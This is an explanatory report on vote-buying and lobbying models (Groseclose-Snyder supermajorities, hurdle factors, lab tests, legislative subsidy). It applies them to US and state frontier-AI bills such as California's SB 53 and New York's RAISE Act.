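The figure of 50% comes from two effects that pull against each other. An extra payment adds to the bill, but it also makes everyone's vote less likely to be decisive, so each member accepts less. If all members have nearly the same loss and the group is large, the total cost of paying *k* members is roughly proportional to

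*k* / √(*m*(1 − *m*/*k*)).

This is smallest when *k* is 3*m*/2. If the losses vary more, the buyer gains more from adding people and may pay the whole chamber.

The model assumes that every member is opposed, so applying it to a real legislature means first setting aside the members who are sure to support the bill. A bill needs 41 votes in the California Assembly. If 21 members were sure supporters, a buyer would need 20 of the other 59, and the cheapest plan would pay at least 29 of them. A researcher who found 29 members receiving help could not conclude that the buyer had miscounted, even though only 20 more votes were needed.

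Paying every member instead of a bare majority saves the most in large chambers. Suppose that all 435 US representatives opposed a bill and that their losses were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Paying 218 of them would cost 218 units, while paying all 435 would cost about 8.3 units, or less than 0.02 each. The real price is probably far higher, because voters can also punish representatives for the vote itself, but the example shows that a chamber's size alone provides little protection against vote-buying.

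The saving also depends on the offers being public. If the buyer approaches members privately, no member can be sure that it has paid more people than it needs. The buyer must then pay the required number of members the maximum amount, which is 2 units in the three-member case. The buyer also loses the saving if it promises to pay only when the bill passes, because a decisive vote then determines the payment as well as the result.

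A buyer can use threats instead of payments. If legislators believe the buyer will punish a no vote, they all vote yes and the buyer spends nothing. The calculated price is then the money the buyer must have available to make the threat believable.

### Why so little money goes into politics

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why Americans spent so little on political campaigns when government decisions were worth so much. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, compared with hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same gap nearly thirty years later. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.

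Legal limits did not explain the gap. Political action committees (PACs), which pass on donations from a company's managers or a union's members, could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle but gave $1,700 on average. About 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

Their most striking example is a 1985 vote on sugar subsidies, which passed by 267 to 146. An earlier study had estimated that a $3,000 contribution almost guaranteed a yes vote and that the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's money. On those figures, the industry bought 64 votes for $192,000, when it needed only four, and secured more than $5 billion over five years. It may have wanted a supermajority, either for the reasons that Louis-Sidois and Musolff give or to guard against a rival. Alternatively, the estimate may include supporters who would have voted yes without the money.

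Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics or care about a cause, much as they give to charity, and not as an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in contributions averaging about $115. Since candidates can raise money from these donors, no single interest group has much leverage. This explanation fits the 2000 data better than it fits AI super PACs, which raise a large share of their money from a few donors with direct interests in the industry.

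Contributions are also only part of what groups spend. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs. A firm may give too little because its competitors would share the benefit of a favourable law. A credible threat of election spending might never appear in the accounts.

Comparing spending with the stakes can mislead. CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preemption is roughly 14,000 times the $43.3 million that AI super PACs had spent by June 2026. But most of the $600 billion is tax revenue, not company profit, and the $43.3 million includes money from both sides. A proper estimate would multiply the buyer's own gain by how much its spending raised the chance of winning.

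Vote-buying models explain more simply why influence is cheap. A buyer without a rival pays only the legislators' price, however much the buyer stands to gain. Ansolabehere and colleagues object that such large profits should attract other buyers. Dal Bó accepts that a second buyer normally ends free influence, but argues that such influence can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. The cost of entry has not kept rivals out of the fight over frontier AI bills, where Leading the Future and Public First each have to allow for what the other will spend.

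## Estimating the price when an opponent can bid back

When a rival can bid for the same legislators, a vote buyer has to pay enough to keep its majority as well as to win it. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) sets out the standard model of this contest. One vote buyer wants a bill to pass and makes its offers first. A rival that prefers the current law sees those offers and then makes its own. Each legislator votes for whichever side leaves her better off, given the two offers and her own leaning. Each buyer pays only the legislators who vote its way.

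The rival will spend up to its willingness to pay, *W*, to stop the bill. Everyone knows *W* and every legislator's leaning. Legislators in this model care about how they vote, not about whether the bill passes, so they don't have to guess whether their votes will be pivotal.

### Making a majority too expensive to break

The audit bill from the earlier example needs four votes from seven legislators. Their leanings, again invented for illustration, are +3 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C, −2 for D, −4 for E, −6 for F and −9 for G. A buyer with no rival pays C 1 unit and D 2 units, so a majority costs 3. If a rival is willing to spend up to 18 units to defeat the bill, it can win C back with a fraction of a unit, because the buyer's payment only just makes up for her dislike of the bill. The bill then fails by four votes to three.

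A legislator's buy-back price equals the buyer's payment to her plus her leaning. If the buyer's coalition has *k* members and the bill needs *q* votes, the rival must win back

*n* = *k* − *q* + 1

of them. The rival will go after the *n* members with the lowest buy-back prices, so the buyer is safe only if those prices add up to at least *W*. (The example assumes that a rival gives up when an attack would cost as much as it gains.) The cheapest way to reach that total is to bring every member to the same buy-back price, *W*/*n*. The buyer therefore pays each member

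*W*/*n* − her leaning,

or nothing if that figure is negative. With *W* at 18, the four possible coalitions cost the following amounts.

| Coalition | Members the rival must win back | Buy-back price of each | Payments, in order from A | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to D | 1 | 18 | 15, 17, 19, 20 | 71 |
| A to E | 2 | 9 | 6, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 48 |
| A to F | 3 | 6 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 45 |
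| A to G | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5, 10.5, 13.5 | 49.5 |

The buyer chooses the coalition of six and pays 45, fifteen times what it would pay without a rival.

Economists call the equal buy-back prices "levelling". Suppose the buyer moved one unit from E to F. E would then cost 5 to win back and F would cost 7, so the rival could win back E and two of the members who still cost 6 for a total of 17, one unit less than the bill's defeat is worth to it. The extra unit spent on F would be wasted because the rival could avoid F. Payments still differ under levelling. F, who dislikes the bill, receives 12, while A, who likes it, receives 3.

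The coalition of six is cheaper than the coalition of four because the rival has to win back more members. With four members, losing any one of them loses the vote, so each needs protection worth the rival's whole 18 units. Once E joins, the rival must win back two, so the buyer can halve the protection to 9 units per member. That saves 36 units on the first four members, while E costs 13. Adding F saves another 15 and costs 12. Adding G would save 9 and cost 13.5, so the buyer stops at six. Nearly all earlier models had predicted or assumed that a buyer would stop at the smallest coalition that could win.

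The rival also changes who receives money. Legislators A and B would get nothing from an unopposed buyer, but here they get 8 units between them. A company that gives heavily to its firmest allies may therefore be protecting votes it already has. To distinguish this from ordinary help with re-election, a researcher would need to find out whether anyone was trying to win those allies over.

The rival never spends anything in this example, even though its presence raises the price from 3 to 45. If the buyer values the bill at more than 45, it pays 45 and the rival gives up. If the buyer values the bill at only 40, it offers nothing, and the rival doesn't need to pay because five of the seven legislators already oppose the bill. Measuring influence by spending would therefore miss the rival's effect.

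### How the rival's willingness to pay changes the price

For the coalition of six, the total price is 2*W* + 9 when *W* is at least 9. The 9 compensates the members for their combined dislike of the bill, and the 2*W* keeps the rival from bidding them away. The buyer must therefore pay two more units for each extra unit the rival would spend.

The best coalition size also grows with the amount the rival would spend. Paying a bare majority of four is cheapest only if that amount is below 3.5 units. The buyer does best to pay five members if it is between 3.5 and 12, six if it is between 12 and 36, and all seven if it is above 36.

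A rival has a reason to exaggerate how much it would spend. If it convinced the buyer that it would spend 30 units when its real limit was 18, the price would rise from 45 to 69 at no cost to the rival. Groups on both sides of the fight over frontier AI bills announce what they have raised or pledged. An announcement could raise the other side's costs on a bill even if the group never spends the money on it.

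*W* is probably the hardest number to estimate. A company might gain billions from stopping a bill but have a board that would approve spending only a few million. An advocacy group's limit is more likely to be what its donors will give. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) note in *Sequential legislative lobbying* that the same model can compare the two sides' budgets instead of their willingness to pay. An analyst should use the rival's budget or its willingness to pay, whichever is lower, and should try more than one figure, because an error in *W* causes an error in the price, usually a larger one.

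Groseclose and Snyder's original paper treated legislators as points on a continuous line. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) reworked the model for a finite number of legislators and derived the exact conditions under which a buyer wants a bare majority or the whole chamber. It also showed that the condition Groseclose and Snyder had called necessary for a bare majority is not necessary.

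Groseclose and Snyder accepted Banks's counterexample in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and explained that their result holds if the buyer leaves at least one member of its coalition unpaid. The corrected result does not cover the coalition of six in the example, which is "flooded", meaning that every member is paid. If *W* were 6, the buyer would choose five members and pay A nothing, and the result would apply. The correction did not affect their main claim, and they pointed out that one of Banks's results gives further reason to expect bare majorities to be rare.

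Even a buyer with no rival may pay more members than it needs, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff found in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), so a large coalition does not prove that the buyer feared competition. The size of the payments is a clue, because tiny payments would not protect a coalition against a well-funded rival.

### What a higher threshold or a second chamber adds

The same method gives a price for each voting rule. Suppose that 100 legislators have no leaning either way. An extra member then brings no dislike of the bill that the buyer must make up for, so the buyer does best to pay all 100. If passage needs *q* votes, the rival must win back 101 − *q* members, and the buyer's total price is

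100/(101 − *q*) × *W*.

A first mover that wants to block the bill also pays all 100 legislators, but its rival must now win over *q* of them, so blocking costs 100/*q* × *W*.

| Votes needed to pass | Price of passing, if the supporter moves first | Price of blocking, if the opponent moves first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 2.00 *W* | 1.96 *W* |
| 60 | 2.44 *W* | 1.67 *W* |
| 67 | 2.94 *W* | 1.49 *W* |

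In each column, *W* is what the other side would spend. If *W* were $10 million, a supporter moving first would need $24.4 million under the US Senate's 60-vote rule, and an opponent moving first would need $16.7 million. These figures illustrate the rule's effect and are not estimates for any real bill. They also depend heavily on the first mover paying all 100 senators. A supporter that paid only 60 would have to pay each of them $10 million, or $600 million in all, because the opponent would need to win back only one.

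Real senators have leanings, so the buyer must adjust these figures. If the 100 senators would together need $5 million to make up for their dislike of a bill, passing it would cost $29.4 million instead of $24.4 million. This addition works as long as the buyer still has to pay every senator something. A senator so strongly in favour that the rival couldn't afford to buy her vote would need no payment.

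Myerson and Diermeier (1999) used this model in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* to compare legislatures with different numbers of chambers. Le Breton and colleagues explain that the 1999 paper assumes neutral legislators and uses the term "hurdle factor" for the multiple of *W* that the first mover needs. The hurdle factor is 2.44 for a single chamber of 100 legislators with a 60-vote rule.

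A second chamber gives the rival another place to stop the bill, so the buyer must pay enough in each chamber that breaking its coalition there would cost the rival *W*. The US House needs 218 of its 435 members to pass a bill. If the buyer's coalition includes all 435, the rival must win back 218 to block the bill, so the House's hurdle factor is 435/218, or about 2.00. Adding the Senate's 2.44 gives about 4.4. If every legislator were neutral, a supporter facing a rival with $10 million would need about $44 million to protect a bill in both chambers.

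A neutral president adds little to this total. To kill the bill with a veto, the rival would also need 146 representatives to block an override. At *W*/218 each, they would cost the rival 0.67 *W*. The buyer therefore only has to raise the rival's price for the president to the remaining 0.33 *W*, which brings the total to about 4.8 *W*.

The governor adds more to the price in California, where overrides are too rare for a bill's supporters to count on. The Assembly and the state Senate each have a hurdle factor of 2, because the rival must win back 40 of the Assembly's 80 members or 20 of the Senate's 40. The governor adds 1, which brings the total to 5 *W*. An opponent moving first could ignore both chambers and secure the governor's veto for *W*. The veto of SB 1047 is consistent with this calculation, but that isn't evidence that lobbying caused the veto.

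A ranking of political power, such as the one that puts the president above every other player, is a poor guide to these prices. Le Breton and colleagues find that when two vote buyers compete, their offers have little to do with the two best-known power indices, Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik. Their model assumes that legislators care about the result of the vote, unlike Groseclose and Snyder's. Even so, a legislator in the model whose vote is more useful to the buyer doesn't always receive a better offer.

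Legislators can raise the hurdle factor themselves. Myerson and Diermeier show that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to add supermajority rules or internal veto players, such as powerful committees. This is because the chamber keeps the whole gain from raising its price but bears only part of the risk that the buyer will give up. If two chambers each have a hurdle factor of 2 and one raises its factor to 3, its members' payments rise by half, but the buyer's total rises by only a quarter, from 4 *W* to 5 *W*. With a single chamber, both would rise by half.

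According to *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016), a second chamber may reduce legislators' bargaining power against a lobby when they must finish by a fixed deadline and the lobby and voters want different things. A bill like the FRONTIER Act has such a deadline because it would expire with the Congress considering it, so the 4.4 figure may be a poor guide to its final weeks.

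### Whether the rival really has the last word

The first mover pays so much in this model because its rival can respond to its bid and it cannot bid again. According to *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected in 2001 that fixed turns are artificial because nothing stops the two interest groups from approaching legislators at the same time.

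Groseclose and Snyder have the defenders of the current law bid second, for two reasons. People who want a new law must first build a coalition, so the defenders can wait and react. That coalition may also have to survive several sessions, which gives its opponents repeated chances to attack.

Both reasons apply to an AI bill moving through a legislature. Scott Wiener's coalition for SB 1047 had to win every one of those votes, and the bill's opponents could still appeal to the governor afterwards. But which side moves last depends on the bill, not on the interest group. A company that opposes a state audit bill is defending current law and can react, but the same company has to move first when it asks Congress to override state laws.

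Election spending fits the model less well, because Leading the Future and Public First raise and spend money over many months and each can respond to the other. Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky studied this kind of contest in papers of 2008 and 2009, which Le Breton and colleagues summarise. The two sides take turns raising their offers for as long as either wants to continue, so neither has the advantage of a guaranteed last move.

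Letting both sides keep bidding can change who wins. If both have fixed budgets, the winner is the side with the larger sum of its budget and half the total value that legislators place on voting its way. When the legislators are neutral, the side with more money wins. Suppose that a bill's supporter has $15 million and its opponent has $10 million, in a chamber of 100 neutral legislators who decide by simple majority. In the Groseclose–Snyder model the supporter needs $20 million, so it gives up, but when both sides can keep bidding it wins because it has the larger budget.

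If neither side has a budget limit, the winner depends on how much each side values victory and on how strongly a group of legislators near the median feel about the bill. A side that starts with fewer than half the votes can win only if it values victory more than its opponent does, by a margin that depends on that group. Other legislators' feelings matter much less than they do when budgets are fixed.

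The amount paid can also change. A buyer that moves only once must pay in advance to protect against a rival's offers. A buyer that can answer every offer may wait until the rival bids, and a rival that expects to lose has little reason to start. The winner might then spend far less than 2 *W*. The result also depends on the form of the offers, because a payment made at once creates different incentives for legislators and buyers than a promise that falls due only if the bill passes.

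These models mostly assume that both sides know exactly how much each legislator would need. *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty* (Buzard and Saiegh, 2016) drops that assumption and models a legislature of three, where a payment makes a legislator more likely to vote the buyer's way but doesn't guarantee it. Even the weaker side has some chance of winning, so both may pay at the same time. That matches the fight over frontier AI bills better than the prediction that only one side spends.

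A payment raises a buyer's chance of winning most when the legislator could easily vote either way, so the money tends to go to moderates. Paying a firm ally adds little because her vote is already likely. This weakens the case for paying A and B in the seven-legislator example, where the buyer had to protect its allies against a rival who knew exactly what they would cost.

Uncertainty also changes the value of levelling. The buyer's payments still bring the legislators who receive them to the same position if all three are equally hard to predict, but not necessarily if some are harder to predict than others. If a legislator leans against a buyer and has a 38% chance of voting its way, doubling the spread of her possible positions raises that chance to 44% without any payment. For a legislator who leans towards the buyer, the same change lowers the chance from 62% to 56%.

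In numerical examples, Buzard and Saiegh find that moderately predictable legislators receive the most relative to what levelling would give them, though they offer this as a conjecture. They also report that votes in the US House support the model, and that moderate members receive more campaign contributions. The contributions alone are weak evidence for the model, because moderates often hold competitive seats and need more money to keep them.

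### How students played the game

Fehrler and Schneider tested the Groseclose–Snyder model with students in Zurich. Students played in pairs, each acting as a lobby competing for the votes of seven legislators, which were computer programs that voted for whichever side left them better off. In some sessions, with 82 students in all, the lobby that wanted the bill made its offers first and the other lobby responded. In the rest, with 80 students, both lobbies made their offers at once.

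The lobby that wanted the bill (the buyer) always gained 300 points from winning, before subtracting its payments. Fehrler and Schneider varied how much its rival would gain and how the legislators leaned. After three practice rounds, each student played seven scenarios, with a new opponent and a randomly chosen role each time. The predictions in the table are for the game in which the lobbies take turns, because no one has solved the simultaneous game for seven legislators.

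| Scenario | Rival's gain from winning | Legislators' leanings | Legislators offered money: predicted | Average when taking turns | Average when moving at once | Buyer's wins: taking turns / at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | −0.5 each | 7 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 80% / 93% |
| 2 | 12 | −19.5 each | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 73% / 75% |
| 3 | 60 | −0.5 each | 7 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 66% / 90% |
| 4 | 60 | −19.5 each | 6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 49% / 78% |
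| 5 | 180 | −19.5 each | 0 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0% / 48% |
| 6 | 12 | +12.5 for three, −19.5 for four | 1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 76% / 85% |
| 7 | 60 | +12.5 for three, −19.5 for four | 6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 49% / 78% |

Students did buy supermajorities. When they took turns, most of the predicted differences between scenarios also appeared. Buyers made offers to fewer legislators when the legislators were more hostile (scenario 1 compared with 2, and 3 with 4). They nearly gave up in scenario 5, where protecting a majority would have cost more than the 300 points it was worth. In scenario 7, where the rival had enough money to win over the buyer's natural allies, most buyers paid a broad coalition, as the model predicts. In scenario 6, where those allies were safe from the rival, the most common choice was to pay a single legislator.

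The number of legislators offered money should have risen from four to six between scenarios 2 and 4, but the average fell from 4.9 to 3.8. About a third of the buyers in scenario 4 offered nothing, although winning was still worth the predicted cost of 238 points. Those who won had an average of 6.2 votes, close to the predicted six. So buyers erred mainly in deciding whether to compete, not in choosing a coalition.

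The model predicted exact amounts poorly. In scenario 1 it predicted a total offer of 25 points, but buyers offered 69 on average. In scenario 4 it predicted 238 points, but they offered 141 on average, partly because so many made no offers. Across the first five scenarios, the predictions explained 42% of the variation in how many legislators buyers tried to pay and 21% of the variation in total offers. An analyst could reasonably use the model to judge whether a rule change will make a majority more expensive, but should be wary of the dollar figure it produces.

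The model also predicts that the buyer will always win or always lose, depending on the scenario. The buyer lost every time in scenario 5, as predicted, but in the six scenarios where it should always have won, it won between 49% and 80% of the time. Most of the failures came from buyers' poor choices, but in 36% of the cases where the rival won against the prediction, the rival had offered more than winning was worth to it. Some students apparently wanted to win for its own sake, and a political donor might too. An estimate of *W* based only on the money at stake would then be too low.

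In scenarios 1 to 4, where all seven legislators had the same leaning, between 85% and 100% of the relevant offers followed the levelling strategy. The share fell to about a third in scenarios 6 and 7, where leanings differed and levelling required different payments. Fehrler and Schneider suggest that many students levelled because offering everyone the same amount was easy, rather than because they saw why it was best. Professional lobbyists have more practice, but they have to guess legislators' leanings, which the students knew exactly.

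The model predicted offers less well when both sides moved simultaneously. It explained only 10% of the variation in the number of legislators offered money across the first five scenarios, and 3% of the variation in total offers. Rivals made offers far more often, as expected when neither side can wait to see the other's offers. Yet the buyer won more often in every scenario than when the two sides took turns. In scenario 5, it won almost half the time, whereas it never won when it moved first.

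For a smaller game with three legislators, Fehrler and Schneider could calculate what both sides should do when they move at once. The rival would gain only 2 points from winning, and the legislators were close to neutral. A buyer that moves first should offer 5 points in total to be certain of winning, while one that moves at the same time as its rival should offer 2.25 on average and accept a small risk of losing. When another 112 students played this game, the order of moves made almost no difference to their offers. Buyers offered an average of 6.5 points when they moved first and 6.7 when both sides moved at once.

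## Using direct lobbying: access, drafting help and support traded for changes

Lobbyists often help legislators who already agree with them, try to change the minds of those who don't, and offer to support a bill, or stop fighting it, if its sponsor changes the text. They can do all of this without giving the legislator money. The vote-buying models, by contrast, start with a legislator who receives something for voting against her own preference.

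### Why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies

Researchers have found since the 1960s that lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if the aim were to change votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by arguing that legislators are usually short of time. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff, but to influence a bill she has to draft amendments, negotiate with colleagues and find votes. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can do part of that work for her for free.

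Suppose a representative's office has 100 working hours a month and always spends 20% of its time on AI bills. A lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken her staff 10 hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and spends 22 of them on AI bills, only two more than before. The other eight hours saved go to other work. The same help would add six hours of AI work in the office of an ally who spends 60% of her time on AI, so lobbyists gain most by helping their strongest supporters.

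A lobbyist can gain more by matching the office's own effort. If the lobbyist works one hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the representative who spends 20 hours gets 40 hours of work. All 20 of the lobbyist's hours go to AI, compared with four if the lobbyist had instead saved the representative's staff 20 hours. The representative may even take staff off other issues to make use of the offer.

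Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying resembles this matching arrangement. A lobbyist cannot offer an amendment or bargain with a committee chair, so the legislator's staff have to contribute work too. The lobbyist's most useful allies are therefore those who can do the most to advance a bill, such as committee chairs and party leaders. By this reasoning, lobbyists should give opponents no help and undecided legislators only a little, because the undecided might waste it.

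The model also explains why legislators welcome groups that have no campaign money to offer. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, which in California means they formally backed the bill and worked on it with its author, Scott Wiener. Wiener had already written SB 1047, so nobody had to persuade him to regulate frontier AI.

A lobbyist's help can make representation less equal even if every legislator votes as she thinks right, because legislators work harder for the interests that can afford to assist them. Hall and Deardorff point out that a legislator who says lobbyists merely help her do her job may be sincere.

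### How to tell help from a trade or an argument

Political scientists have two older explanations of lobbying, which imply different patterns of behaviour. In the first, lobbying is an exchange, usually of campaign help for votes. In the second, lobbyists use what they know about a policy or voters' opinions to persuade legislators.

| Explanation | Legislators who should get the most attention | What should change |
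| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange | The undecided and the mildly opposed | Their votes, in return for a benefit |
| Persuasion | The undecided and weak supporters | Their beliefs, and then their votes |
| Legislative subsidy | The strongest and most effective supporters | How much work they do; their votes stay the same |

To tell persuasion, exchange and subsidy apart, a researcher needs to know where the legislator stood beforehand, what the lobbyist gave her and what she did next. An undecided senator who backs an audit bill after reading a lobbyist's study, and was offered nothing else, was probably persuaded. If the lobbyist brought no new information but promised help with her campaign, an exchange is more likely. If she was already a co-sponsor and used the lobbyist's drafts to offer six amendments, she received a subsidy.

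Even good records can mislead, because an allied legislator who already plans to work harder on a bill may call the lobbyist herself. A researcher could look for a change in the help that had nothing to do with the legislator's plans, such as a lobbyist's retirement, and see whether the legislator then worked less on the issue. Votes are a poor measure of the help's effect, because a lobbyist may give an ally a list of wavering colleagues to win over, and a study of the lobbyist's own contacts would miss those votes.

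Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change votes, and expect it when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote will decide the matter and the result is in doubt. The result was not in doubt in the final votes on some of the main state bills. The California Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0. The companies had much more to gain from changing the text before the vote than from winning over one more member.

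### Lobbyists, a staff trip and a $600 billion estimate

Six technology companies employed 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, took the figure from Issue One, a political reform group. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed the rest.

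These lobbyists do not all work on frontier AI bills. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's lobbyists also dealt with online child safety and energy that spring, while Anthropic's dealt with export controls and military procurement. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The headcount measures how many lobbyists the companies can send, but testing Hall and Deardorff's prediction would require knowing whom those lobbyists met.

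Industry groups also gain access to congressional staff. In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that they met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and a member of Majority Whip Tom Emmer's staff. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went.

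On 4 June, four days after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have required audits twice a year and barred new state AI rules for three years. The trade group praised it. The draft ran to 269 pages, so most of it was probably written before the Austin trip. The trip could more easily have influenced later revisions, or how the aides advised their employers to respond.

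The choice of guests partly fits the subsidy model, because subcommittee counsels and a party whip's staff can do a great deal for a bill. The trip could have been help for allies or an attempt at persuasion, depending on what each aide's employer already thought about preemption. The briefing papers, and any amendments that resembled them, would be better evidence of influence than the dates.

Lobbyists also supply numbers. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the trade group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, adds two estimates for the ten years to 2035:

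- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services. Wagener assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption raises its use by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving, which he expects contractors to pass on in full.
- **Extra tax revenue, $561 billion.** Researchers at Penn Wharton estimated that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener builds up to that gain year by year and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the additional output in tax.

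Wagener's tax estimate is flawed because it credits preemption with the whole 1.5% gain in output that Penn Wharton estimated for AI. This treats AI as if it would add nothing to output while state laws remained in force. His estimate for contracts is more modest, because it assumes only that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20%. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain in output, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion.

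Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. That choice doesn't make the share he assigns to preemption conservative.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled by November, even though Wagener had assumed in May that AI would do more for both workers' productivity and economic growth. It rose because he changed the method. In May he counted the extra output as a flat $120 billion a year, while in November he let the annual gain build up until it reached $659 billion in 2035.

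CCIA published the larger figure while Congress was considering whether to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Wagener urged Congress to include the saving when estimating the cost of legislation, and suggested that the saving could fund a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen. Legislators who already favoured preemption could use these claims in speeches or budget negotiations, but undecided legislators had good reason to check the arithmetic. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

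### When a company trades its opposition for changes

A company that dislikes a bill can offer to stop fighting it if the sponsor weakens it, and both may gain from the deal. Suppose the sponsor values a strict law at 10 units and a weaker one at 7. With the company opposed, the strict bill has a 40% chance of becoming law, so it is worth 4 units to her on average. If the company's support raises the weaker bill's chance to 80%, that bill is worth 5.6 units, and she should accept the deal.

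The company might lose 10 units under the strict law and 3 under the weaker one. Its expected loss falls from 4 to 2.4, even though the chance of a law rises from 40% to 80%. Its support for the weaker bill is therefore not evidence that it wanted any law.

The sponsor usually has to amend the bill before the company supports it, and the company can still go on opposing it. To show that a bargain took place, a researcher needs an early version of the bill, the company's request for a change, a later version that contains the change, and a shift in the company's position afterwards. A governor who might veto the bill can also demand changes, and may want the same ones as the company.

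### California's SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 was on course to require outside audits. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits of whether large developers followed their own safety plans. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The committee also wanted the bill to cover only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

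Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. He removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies that used a model only internally could now report its risks to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for a second hearing on 11 September, said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

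Anthropic was not among the supporters the committee named in July, but it endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments (Anthropic (2025)). Its letter to the committee praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said that Anthropic and many other developers already followed the practices in question. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but Anthropic may also have liked the general approach and waited for the final wording. A record of Anthropic asking for the audits to be dropped would be stronger evidence of a bargain.

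CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for his changes but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also remained opposed. One of the trade groups' remaining complaints was that the bill exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous. Wiener had just made that problem worse by raising the revenue threshold in response to the opposition.

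Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had a strong reason to accept what the administration wanted. That makes it hard to say how much of the weakening the companies caused.

Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He said he couldn't speak for them. A company that leaves the opposition to its trade group can benefit from changes to a bill without publicly defending the request for them. A record of who changed position should therefore include the companies that said nothing, as well as those that registered support or opposition.

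### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor has unusually strong bargaining power over bills because she can send legislators a rewritten version and sign the original on condition that they pass the agreed changes the following year. Kathy Hochul used this power in December 2025, when she crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

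| Provision | Bill that legislators passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives were at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers could not release them | No ban | No ban |

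Legislators recovered the reporting deadline and part of the penalties. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they also won a new state office to oversee AI and a duty for developers to describe their precautions "in detail". They gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. Developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before they release a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

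New York's RAISE Act now reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's SB 53 does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the revenue test replaced one based on computing. The earlier test could have covered a well-funded developer with little revenue. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

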